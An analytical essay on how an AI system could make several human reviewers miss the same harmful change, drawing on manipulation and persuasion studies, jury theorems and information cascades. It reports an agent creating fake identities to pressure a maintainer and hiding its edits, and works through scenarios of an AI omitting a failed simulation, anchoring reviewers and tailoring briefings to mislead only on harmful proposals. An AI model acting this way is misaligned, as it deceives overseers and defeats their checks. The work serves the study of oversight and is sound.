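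A manipulating source can also respond to a refusal by rewording the change and submitting it again, which an indifferent cause would not do. If reviewers judge each version without regard to earlier refusals and the joint miss rate stays at 1 in 1,000, a source that tries up to 20 versions of each harmful change gets about 2% of its harmful changes through. At ten harmful changes a year, that is one every five years instead of one per century, assuming the source learns nothing from the refusals. But good reviewers explain their refusals, which also tells the source what to fix. However, reviewers who track resubmissions should find 20 rejected versions of one change suspicious.

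### How far a one-sided source can move people

The best evidence so far on how much θ changes with the argument comes from people who aren't reviewers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 crowd workers in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

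The study separates propensity from efficacy. Propensity is how often the model's replies contain a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour after the chat than after reading the cards. The researchers measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies contained a cue when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal.

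The clearest figures on efficacy are for people who started out against the side that the cards or the model favoured. The table gives the share of them who ended up on that side.

| Domain | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model did best in finance. In health it beat the cards only when it was instructed to manipulate, and the drop from 46% to 41% is small enough to be chance. Participants in the health domain found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The health cards also took the form of reviews by other users, which may have made them harder to beat.

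People's actions changed less than their beliefs. The share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to about 40%, and the share willing to stake a bonus on their investment plan rose from 52% to about 61%. The other four measures of action, which included donating money and buying a supplement, showed no significant effect. A reviewer's approval is also an action, though it requires less of the reviewer than giving up a bonus would.

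Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pool the different conditions, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the AI. Even so, a company with plants on three continents shouldn't assume that a test at one plant holds for the others.

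How often the AI used manipulative cues was a poor guide to how much it influenced people. The rate of cues more than tripled when the AI was told to manipulate, but in 9 of 12 comparisons this instruction made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging another group was associated with more. So if the plant scanned the AI system's summaries and found little manipulative wording, it could not conclude that its approvers' miss rates were safe. The scan would also be unreliable. The researchers detected cues with a language model that was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

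Akbulut and colleagues also point out that their efficacy figures include ordinary persuasion, and some of the effect may come from a conversation being more engaging than a card.

When any one of several approvers can stop a bad decision, a moderate effect on each of them can greatly raise the chance that they all miss the problem. Suppose a misleading account doubled each approver's odds of a miss, roughly what the model did to the odds of switching sides on policy. Each approver's miss rate would rise from 10% to 18%, and the chance that three independent approvers all miss would rise sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the odds tripled, as they did in finance, that chance would rise sixteenfold. Nobody has measured such an effect on plant reviewers, so these figures only illustrate how the effect compounds when it reaches every approver.

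### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

A human contractor with a bad proposal can also choose the moment and the argument, but an AI system may argue more persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, they tried to shift people's opinions about British policies, measured on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved people about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. They beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part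 of a £1 bonus to charity. The professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length and set it against debaters who had practised on the system that beat them, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from speed and length, so this explanation is likely but not proven. Even with these limits,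 the AI still moved opinion by roughly 10 points, as the practised debaters did.

The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with a sense of having learned a lot. A process engineer who feels well informed after a long justification may therefore feel that way partly because of its false claims.

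The effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring if a board reconsiders its decisions every year, but the fading comes too late if the board's approval changes an alarm setting the same afternoon.

It is unclear how much of this applies to trained reviewers. The participants in both projects were mostly paid online volunteers with no professional duty to refuse anything. Knowing the subject helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. An engineer can also check a pressure limit by recalculating it, which isn't possible with an opinion about railways. The researchers in both projects told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do but not how often they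 would do it unasked. The experiments also tested people one at a time, so they don't show how often several people would fall for the same account. The results make it hard to assume that θ stays the same when the argument changes, but they don't provide a new value for it.

### An agent presses a maintainer

In July 2026, an AI system tried to get past a real human barrier without being instructed to deceive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a simulated hacking exercise with agents, which are AI systems that act on their own over many steps. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

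In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Strangers can propose changes to such projects, and a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve its change, but the maintainer refused.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the first person to object was a computer science student in Texas, who spotted the code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, told him he was mistaken, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then tested the code and found that he had been right. He told Reuters, in a report carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he had taken the agent for a person "because it was clearly lying to me".

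The student couldn't refuse the change, so he wasn't strictly a human barrier, but the agent still treated him as an obstacle. Its second account made one source look like two people who had reached the same view separately. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, which would also have defeated anyone counting refusals by account.

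AISI had created unusual conditions by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so they are closer to one case than to 19 separate ones.

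There is also little to compare it with. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that AISI said incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in the preceding weeks had not involved deceiving people. One refusal is not enough to estimate a maintainer's miss rate, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases.

### Which conclusions need intent

Several reviewers can fail together without any manipulation. A summary that leaves out a failed test misleads all three approvers, whether the AI system left it out on purpose or by mistake. The findings about quantity probably apply to honest mistakes as well, since a system that is sincerely wrong can produce 37 confident claims.

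Audits can cope with honest errors, though. An error that misleads people in 5% of cases will show up in about 5% of a large enough set of test cases, and succeeding won't make it more common. As long as the plant and its proposals stay much the same, the audited joint miss rate is a fair forecast. Three conclusions do depend on a strategic source. The forecast can fail although nothing about the reviewers has changed, rare combinations of bad conditions can occur far more often than they would by chance, and a refusal may lead only to a better-worded attempt.

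These three may not require intent. Suppose the plant's software team drafts every proposal in several styles and keeps whichever style wins the most approvals. After a year, the summaries could be very good at getting approval but no better at describing the changes, even though neither the team nor the AI system set out to mislead anyone. AISI likewise describes its agent's deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. An analyst can therefore set aside the system's intentions and ask whether the cases, the timing or the arguments respond to the reviewers' verdicts. One way to check is to compare the proposals before and after a refusal. If the board rejects an unsafe temperature limit and the next proposal has a safer one, the source has corrected an error. If the limit is the same and only the justification has changed, the plant should stop relying on its audited miss rates.

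## Shared framing and shared information

A source that rewrites its justification but keeps the same limit is trying to change how the reviewers interpret the facts. In shared framing, the reviewers have the relevant facts, but one source has set the question, the default, the comparison and the order of the evidence. A source could also decide which facts reach anyone, which is shared information.

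*Jury Theorems* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's overview of the mathematics of group judgement, distinguishes two reasons why even secret votes can be correlated. Voters may share evidence, such as witness reports, or they may share influences on their perspective, such as common concepts or hypotheses.

### A proposal with nothing false in it

Suppose the AI system at the plant proposes raising a reactor's high-pressure alarm from 8 bar to 9.5 bar. With the alarm at 8 bar, the alarm responder has 20 minutes to act before the pressure becomes dangerous. At 9.5 bar, the responder has six minutes, which is too few. The proposal accurately includes every relevant fact, including the six minutes.

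The system still has a lot of freedom in how it presents them. It asks whether a higher limit would reduce false alarms, which it would. It sends the form with "approve" already selected. It compares 9.5 bar with a discarded option of 11 instead of with the current 8, so 9.5 looks moderate. It discusses false alarms for six pages before it covers response times.

The operator, who has dealt with false alarms all winter, agrees that the change would help. The system asks the engineer whether the vessel can withstand 9.5 bar, and the engineer correctly calculates that it can. It asks the board whether the benefit justifies the cost, which is small. All three answer truthfully, but the system never asks any of them whether six minutes is long enough.

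The reviewers here mainly need a reason to look at a fact they already have. The operator might remember that the last pressure rise took ten minutes to bring under control. The engineer might work from a checklist that starts with response time, even if the proposal starts with something else. A board member might ask what the limit is now. Any one of these could stop the change. But if the system also wrote the checklist, the checklist may have the same gap as the proposal.

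### Anchors, and the Madrid fingerprint

The 11-bar option works as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A figure in an engineering document looks far more relevant than one from a wheel, but an engineer who can calculate a safe limit should be swayed less than someone guessing about the UN.

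The medians show that an anchor tends to move people in the same direction. Calculating a joint miss rate would also require knowing how often two people who saw the same number both ended up on the wrong side of some limit, which the medians don't show.

Forensic examiners are closer to the plant's reviewers, since they are trained professionals who have to give a verdict. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months, without knowing when. Each then received a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real criminal investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. But a colleague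 told each participant that the pair was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in its search for the Madrid train bomber, which implied that the prints did not match.

Only one of the five kept their earlier verdict. Three now declared a definite non-match, and one decided there was too little information to tell. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and had been told to ignore the context, so telling reviewers to disregard the framing is probably not much of a defence.

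The study tested only five experts, and the researchers didn't retest them without the misleading story, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Four of the five changed their minds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% for the share of experts whom such a story would sway. Dror and colleagues argue that even one susceptible expert in five would have serious implications for criminal justice, which seems fair. However, they measured only individual error. Each expert saw a different pair of prints, so no two could make a mistake on the same case. If three experts heard the same story about the same prints and it swayed each of them independently, the chance that all three would be swayed is about 2% at the bottom of that interval and over 95% at the top.

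In the actual Madrid case, several FBI and other examiners confirmed a false fingerprint match, which led to the arrest of an innocent man. Context may have misled them all, but some may have relied on the first examiner's verdict, so we can't tell from this case how much the framing contributed.

Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. In earlier experiments by the same group, an emotional context made university students more likely to see a match between ambiguous fingerprints but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or didn't. *A Biased Opinion* reports that, in fictitious cases that came with DNA results, participants were more vulnerable to a misleading result when the fingerprint comparison was harder. The plant's approvers are therefore probably less likely to be misled about whether a vessel can withstand 9.5 bar, which they can calculate, than about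 whether six minutes is enough.

A frame that makes hard cases harder and leaves easy ones unchanged also raises the joint miss rate by more than the reviewers' individual miss rates would suggest. In Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two reviewers, the joint miss rate exceeds the product of the individual rates by the variance of the difficulty function, and such a frame increases that variance.

### The missing test

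Now suppose that the system ran 40 simulations before proposing 9.5 bar. In one of them, with unusually warm feed, the pressure rose too fast for the responder to act in time. The system's summary leaves out that simulation and covers only the other 39.

The operator reads the summary. The engineer asks for the data and gets a spreadsheet that the system exported without the fortieth run. The board sees slides that the system drafted from the summary. The plant's records will show three reviews of three documents, but all three documents are based on the same selection of data.

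A good question helps less here than it did against framing, because an engineer who asks about response times will get 39 reassuring ones. At least one reviewer needs a fact from another source. The operator may have seen the pressure climb that fast on a hot afternoon and written it in the shift log. The engineer could run the simulation on a separate computer, or a board member could phone another plant that tried the same limit.

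Some organisations already have people who could supply such facts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes several layers of human oversight that look at different things. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer looks for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients. The designer could notice a problem that no single report reveals, as long as the AI system doesn't also prepare the designer's data.

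Giving one reviewer an outside fact can help as much as adding many reviewers. Suppose a reviewer with only the summary misses 90% of changes like this one, and a reviewer who also knows about the hot afternoon misses 10%. If their errors are independent, three reviewers with only the summary would all miss such a change 73% of the time. Telling one of them about the hot afternoon cuts this to 8%. The plant would need 24 reviewers with only the summary to do as well.

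### A ceiling that more readers can't raise

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is more often right than wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors all see the same body of evidence rather than the crime itself. If that evidence is misleading, even a juror who interprets it perfectly will reach the wrong verdict.

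In their model, each juror interprets the evidence independently and is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal reader would. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward the chance that the evidence isn't misleading but never exceeds it.

The plant approves a change only if nobody refuses it, and the model covers that arrangement as well. Let m be the probability that the summary is misleading, and p the probability that a reviewer reads it as an ideal reader would. If the change is harmful, the chance that n reviewers all approve it is

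m × pⁿ + (1 − m) × (1 − p)ⁿ

The left-hand term covers misleading summaries that everyone reads correctly, and the right-hand term covers sound summaries that everyone misreads. In the table's invented example, 5% of summaries are misleading, reviewers read summaries correctly 95% of the time, and one in ten proposed changes is harmful.

| Reviewers | Harmful changes that all approve | Sound changes that someone refuses | Harmful share of approved changes |
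|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 19% | 0.58% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 43% | 0.58% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 80% | 0.58% |

Reviewers beyond the third catch additional harmful changes almost entirely by accident. As more people review a change, someone eventually misreads a misleading summary and rejects the change for a bad reason, but the same kind of mistake also blocks sound changes. About 1 approved change in 172 is harmful, and adding more reviewers would not lower that rate. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that if the evidence in a trial is too weak, even ten million jurors voting unanimously can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

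This also affects how much the plant should value a reviewer who catches 20% of the bad cases that the others let through. The 20% is real protection if that reviewer knows something that the summary left out. But if the reviewer simply refuses every fifth proposal for no good reason, the plant could do as well by refusing a fifth of proposals at random.

Shared framing can make a group even less reliable than its evidence. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence correctly, and that jurors' misreadings are independent. A frame that all the reviewers share can undermine both assumptions. If it makes each reviewer more likely to misread the evidence than to read it correctly, a larger group becomes more likely to reject what the evidence supports.

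Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, work out what this means for majority votes, which the plant's board might use. They divide problems into easy ones, where each voter is right with some probability p above one half, and hard ones, where each is right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy. If p is 0.8 and 30% of problems are easy, one board member is right 38% of the time, but a very large board is right only about 30%. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that most problems could stay hard for long, since voters who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions. But a board that a source is deceiving may not find out until after an accident.

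### Twenty sources or twenty files

Most groups have more than one source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, calculate how much each additional source can help. In their model, each source supplies a number, which is positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. The numbers vary around +1 or −1, depending on which option is correct, with standard deviation σ. An ideal reader adds them up and goes by the sign of the total. With k sources, the total has a mean of +k or −k and a standard deviation of σ√k. If the numbers are normally distributed, the ideal reader is right with probability

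Φ(√k / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 2, this is 69% for one source, 87% for five and 99% for twenty. A majority vote can't beat the ideal reader, however many people vote, and it does worse if there is any source that voters might miss. Improving on 87% therefore takes better or additional sources, and adding voters won't do it.

The calculation assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Twenty files that the plant's AI system exported may provide little more evidence than one, because a single omission could affect them all.

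Reviewers usually also know things that the source didn't tell them, so a lot depends on how often they set their own judgement aside. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, describe a model by Philip Boland and colleagues in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader. Left to themselves, the voters are right with probability p, but each follows the leader with probability f. When the leader is wrong, a large majority will still be right only if (1 − f) × p is more than one half, which means

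f < 1 − 1/(2p)

Voters who are right 90% of the time on their own can therefore follow the leader up to 44% of the time before enlarging the board stops helping when the leader is wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) points out in its review of this literature that if everyone follows the same source, the group reproduces that source's verdict.

A chain of vetoes also becomes less reliable. If each of the plant's three approvers follows the AI system 44% of the time and otherwise misses 1 harmful change in 10, all three will miss about 1 in 8 of the harmful changes that the system recommends, instead of the claimed 1 in 1,000.

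### Facts that nobody adds up

The approvers may together know enough to refuse a change and still all approve it. Suppose each piece of evidence has a score, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model. The operator, the engineer and the board have all read the summary, which supports the 9.5-bar limit and scores +2. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, which scores −1. Each approver's total is +1, so all three approve. But the combined evidence totals 2 − 3 = −1, so anyone who had all of it would refuse. The summary influences three verdicts and each objection only one, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call "overcounting widespread evidence".

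Psychologists call a problem like this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. When every member had read everything, the groups usually picked the best candidate. In other groups, each member had read about only some of that candidate's merits. These groups usually picked a worse candidate, even though they could have found the best one by pooling what they knew. Stasser and Titus concluded that group discussion tends to focus on information members already share. The students reached a single group verdict after talking, so the experiment doesn't show how often people deciding separately would all make the same mistake. If the plant's approvers never meet, they have no chance to pool what they know.

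Some facts look harmless until someone combines them. The operator knows that an actuator is broken, so someone has to close a valve by hand. The engineer knows that a new catalyst makes the pressure climb faster. Neither would refuse the change for that reason alone, but together the two facts mean the responder has far too little time to close the valve. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion reliably helps groups use facts that matter only in combination.

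They also find that discussion can make overcounting worse in four situations: when members start with entirely separate evidence, when people are bad at explaining what they know but good at taking in what they hear, when some of the evidence is much easier to explain than the rest, and when some is much easier to understand. An AI system's summary would usually be easy to explain and to understand, because it is fluent and everyone already has a copy, while an operator's unease about a valve may be hard to put into words. A source might be able to outweigh such objections just by writing more of what everybody reads.

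### Two clinicians, one piece of advice

People outside the plant can also depend on the same AI advice. Two clinicians may consult one diagnostic system about a scan, or two programmers may review a code change using the same AI-written summary. Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human overseers can miss inaccurate AI output and that oversight can introduce errors of its own. An individual overseer's error rate doesn't show how often two overseers would miss the same mistake.

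If the system gives wrong advice on 10% of scans, and each clinician misses the problem in 60% of those and 5% of the rest, both will miss it in 3.8% of all scans. As with the plant's bad cases, this is well above the product of their individual miss rates, which is 1.1%.

Even the 3.8% figure assumes that the two clinicians make mistakes independently once the advice is wrong. If the same wrong advice always persuades both, the joint miss rate could reach 6.2%. If their misses overlap as little as possible, it could be as low as 2.2%. The individual miss rate is 60% in both cases, so to find the joint rate an experimenter would have to give several people the same scans with the same advice and report which scans they missed together.

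Agreement between the two clinicians won't settle the matter. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If advisers err independently, unanimity is strong evidence. Three advisers who are each right 90% of the time are right 99.9% of the time when they all agree. But in simulations with correlated errors, panels could be unanimously wrong more often than independence predicts. Sasahara and colleagues modelled AI advisers but say their basic calculation applies equally to jurors. They also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A plant manager who sees three signatures on a form could easily treat them as three independent checks when they are not.

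### When a common briefing is worth having

Reviewers with no common briefing can also fail because they misunderstand their task. A board member who doesn't know what the alarm is for will miss things that a five-minute explanation would have helped them catch. In *A Biased Opinion*, correct DNA results improved accuracy when participants were otherwise doing less well. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter that group discussion doesn't deserve its reputation for spoiling voters' independence. Ideally, discussion makes each voter more competent and the majority more reliable.

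A 2024 paper gives an example with five sources, where each person has only a 20% chance of knowing what any given source shows. Without discussion, the majority's chance of being right stays below the 87% ceiling, however large the group is. If people share half of what they know and take in 85% of what others share, a large enough group can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling.

That is a good argument for pooling what different people know, but a weaker one for letting the AI system brief everyone, because the briefing adds only one source, which every reviewer shares. Whether the briefing helps depends on how often it misleads and how many reviewers there are.

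Suppose that reviewers without a briefing each miss 20% of harmful changes, independently. An accurate briefing lowers this to 5%, and a misleading one raises it to 80%. Let w be the share of harmful changes on which the briefing misleads. With n reviewers, the briefing lowers the joint miss rate if

(1 − w) × 0.05ⁿ + w × 0.8ⁿ < 0.2ⁿ

| Reviewers | The briefing helps if it misleads on fewer than |
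|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of harmful changes |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

A briefing that misleads reviewers on 5% of harmful changes would cut each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to about 9%, but it would raise the rate at which all three reviewers miss the same change from 0.8% to 2.6%. A plant that tested its reviewers one at a time would see a large improvement and adopt the briefing, even though about three times as many harmful changes would then get through.

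The comparison is somewhat unfair to the briefing, because reviewers without one would hardly be independent either, since some changes would confuse all of them. If that made their joint miss rate 2% instead of 0.8%, the briefing could mislead on up to 3.9% of harmful changes and still help. The exact limits in the table depend on invented numbers, but each additional reviewer lowers the share of misleading briefings that the plant can tolerate, as long as a misleading briefing is worse than none and an accurate one is better.

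If the source is honest, w is an error rate that the plant can estimate from past cases, but a source that is manipulating the reviewers can choose w. It could brief them accurately on every harmless proposal and mislead them on every harmful one. If 1 proposal in 100 were harmful, its briefings would be accurate 99% of the time, but w would be 100%.

The safest material to share is therefore whatever stays the same from one proposal to the next, such as what the alarm is for and how to read its units. Someone at the plant can check that material once, and the AI system can't tailor it to win approval for a particular change.

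## Trust transfer from earlier approvals

The plant's AI system can tailor a briefing to each proposal, but it doesn't control who signs the form. The operator signs first, the engineer sees that signature before starting work, and the board sees both signatures. Trust transfer happens here if the engineer relies on the operator's approval instead of examining the change. This makes manipulation much easier, because deceiving the operator may be enough.

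An earlier approval can influence the next reviewer in three ways. It is evidence that the change is safe, since competent people approve safe changes more often than harmful ones. It can also make a thorough check feel like wasted work. And if the person who signed is senior, refusing means contradicting them. A plant could prevent the last two effects by hiring diligent people who aren't afraid of their bosses, but those people would still treat a colleague's signature as evidence that the change is safe.

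### Sensible people in a queue

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who reason correctly can end up ignoring what they know. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint about whether it is worth adopting, and sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any hint the next person could have. From then on, everyone makes the same choice whatever their hint, so later people learn nothing new from those choices.

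One of the paper's examples is a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that two journals have already rejected it has a reason to doubt it, however good it looks. Because the first acceptance ends the process, only rejections can accumulate. In the plant's approval chain, by contrast, any refusal is final, so a reviewer late in the chain sees only approvals.

Suppose that good and bad proposals are equally common and that each reviewer's own evidence points the right way 70% of the time. A bad proposal then goes through the chain as follows:

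1. The operator has only their own evidence, which makes the proposal look good 30% of the time. The operator approves in those cases.
2. If the engineer's evidence also looks good, the engineer approves. If it looks bad, it exactly cancels the operator's approval, and the engineer tosses a coin. The engineer therefore approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%.
3. The board sees two approvals. Even if its own evidence looks bad, the proposal is still 57% likely to be good, so the board approves whatever its evidence shows.

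The chain passes 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%, of bad proposals. Additional reviewers would reason as the board did and stop none of them. Three reviewers who never saw each other's verdicts would pass 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad proposals.

The figure depends heavily on the paper's convention of breaking ties with a coin toss. An engineer who instead follows their own evidence in a tie approves only when that evidence looks good, which lowers the figure to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The engineer's signature is then more informative, so the board has even better reason to follow it.

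| How the three reviewers decide | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass if the source always deceives the first reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees earlier verdicts | 2.7% | 34% | 9% |
| They see approvals, and ties follow their own evidence | 9% | 49% | 30% |
| They see approvals, and ties go to a coin toss | 19.5% | 60% | 65% |

These reviewers are all acting reasonably. With the coin toss, the chain reaches the right decision on 70% of proposals, compared with 66% when nobody sees earlier verdicts, because independent reviewers refuse so many good proposals. But a safety review exists mainly to stop bad proposals, and the chain that shares verdicts approves about seven times as many of them as independent reviewers do.

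If most proposals are good, deceiving one reviewer can be enough to get a bad one approved. Suppose nine in ten are good, and each reviewer considers approving a bad proposal four times as serious as refusing a good one. A reviewer should then approve only if the proposal is more than 80% likely to be good. When the operator's evidence looks bad, that likelihood is 79%, so the operator refuses. An engineer who has the same bad-looking evidence but has seen the operator's signature puts the likelihood at 90% and signs. Everyone after the engineer signs too. A source that deceives the operator therefore gets its change through every time, without needing to know who the other reviewers are.

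The plant's approvers each miss 10% of harmful changes rather than 30%. With even odds and the coin toss, an engineer who sees the operator's approval misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, of harmful changes. THERP's equation for "high" dependence gives the same figure. Under THERP, the 55% would also apply to the board, for a joint miss rate of 3.0%. In a cascade, the board always approves what the operator and engineer have approved, so the joint miss rate is 5.5%, and one harmful change gets through about every 22 months.

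People behave roughly like this in the laboratory. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, announced a guess to the others, and earned money if it was right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow. Participants could not save effort by copying and had no boss present, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that inference alone can cause a cascade. However, only a few people guessed in each round, and they knew exactly how reliable a draw was, while an engineer rarely knows how reliable an operator's judgement is.

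A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little information. In the example, the board follows two signatures, which contain less evidence than two people's full reasons would. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people see earlier hints as well as earlier choices. In that version, a long enough run of contrary hints changes people's minds. If the plant's reviewers shared their evidence along with their verdicts, three of them would approve 12% of bad proposals instead of 19.5%, and five would approve 6.5%. This works only if the reviewers have separate evidence. If all three took their hints from the AI system's summary, they would be sharing the same hint.

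### What copying does to a correlation

Opinion-leader models, such as the one by Boland and colleagues, skip the reasoning and simply assume that people sometimes copy. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out the correlation this produces. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, and each voter follows with probability π, the correlation between two voters' verdicts is

ρ = π²

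The square appears because the leader connects two voters' verdicts only when both follow the leader. Each voter's accuracy stays the same, so testing people one at a time would not reveal the copying.

At the plant, the leader could be the operator. If the engineer and the board each follow the operator's verdict half the time, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the operator but only 0.25 with the other. An auditor who compared only the engineer and the board would report modest dependence, even though all three approvers would miss the same 3% of harmful changes, instead of the 0.1% expected if they judged independently.

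The formula also converts the earlier limit on following a wrong leader into a correlation. For board members who are right 90% of the time on their own, the 44% limit corresponds to a correlation of 0.20. For members who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 29%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. So a correlation that looks negligible may cancel the benefit of a larger board. Karge's conversion doesn't hold when the leader's accuracy differs from the members'. It therefore doesn't cover a source that lies only about harmful changes, because that source is far less accurate than the members on those changes.

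### Less work for everyone

Hospitals use independent double checks, in which two clinicians separately work out what a patient should receive and then compare results. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, explains how easily the second clinician loses that independence. If a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe contains 5 units of insulin, the nurse has already supplied the answer, and the colleague may repeat any error the nurse made.

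The medication safety institute ISMP Canada has calculated that if two people each make an error 5% of the time, and err independently, having the second check the first's work would reduce the error rate to 1 in 400. Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy that cites this calculation in its newsletter, also says the literature suggests double checks reduce medication errors by about 30%. That would lower a 5% error rate only to 3.5%, so the second person would be missing 70% of the first person's errors. In THERP's formula, *a* would be about 0.68, between "high" and "complete" dependence.

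Some of that 70% may have causes other than trust, such as busy nurses skipping the check or mistakes happening after it. The 30% figure comes from a newsletter's summary of other research, so it is a rough guide at best. But a small correction would not close the gap between 1 in 400 and 1 in 29.

Getting people to follow a double-check procedure more closely doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Children's Hospital Association, 2021) describes a Michigan hospital that ran at least four projects in five years to make nurses follow its procedure more closely. Its medication error rates did not change appreciably, and it eventually cut the number of drugs that needed two nurses. This is one hospital with no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the nurses were trusting each other, checking without paying attention, or making errors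 that a second check wouldn't catch.

Political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument that extra checkers can reduce effort. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. He thought extra guards could backfire in three ways. They might share a weakness with the existing guards (common-mode error), each guard might do less because others were on duty (social shirking), or managers who felt safer might take more risks (overcompensation).

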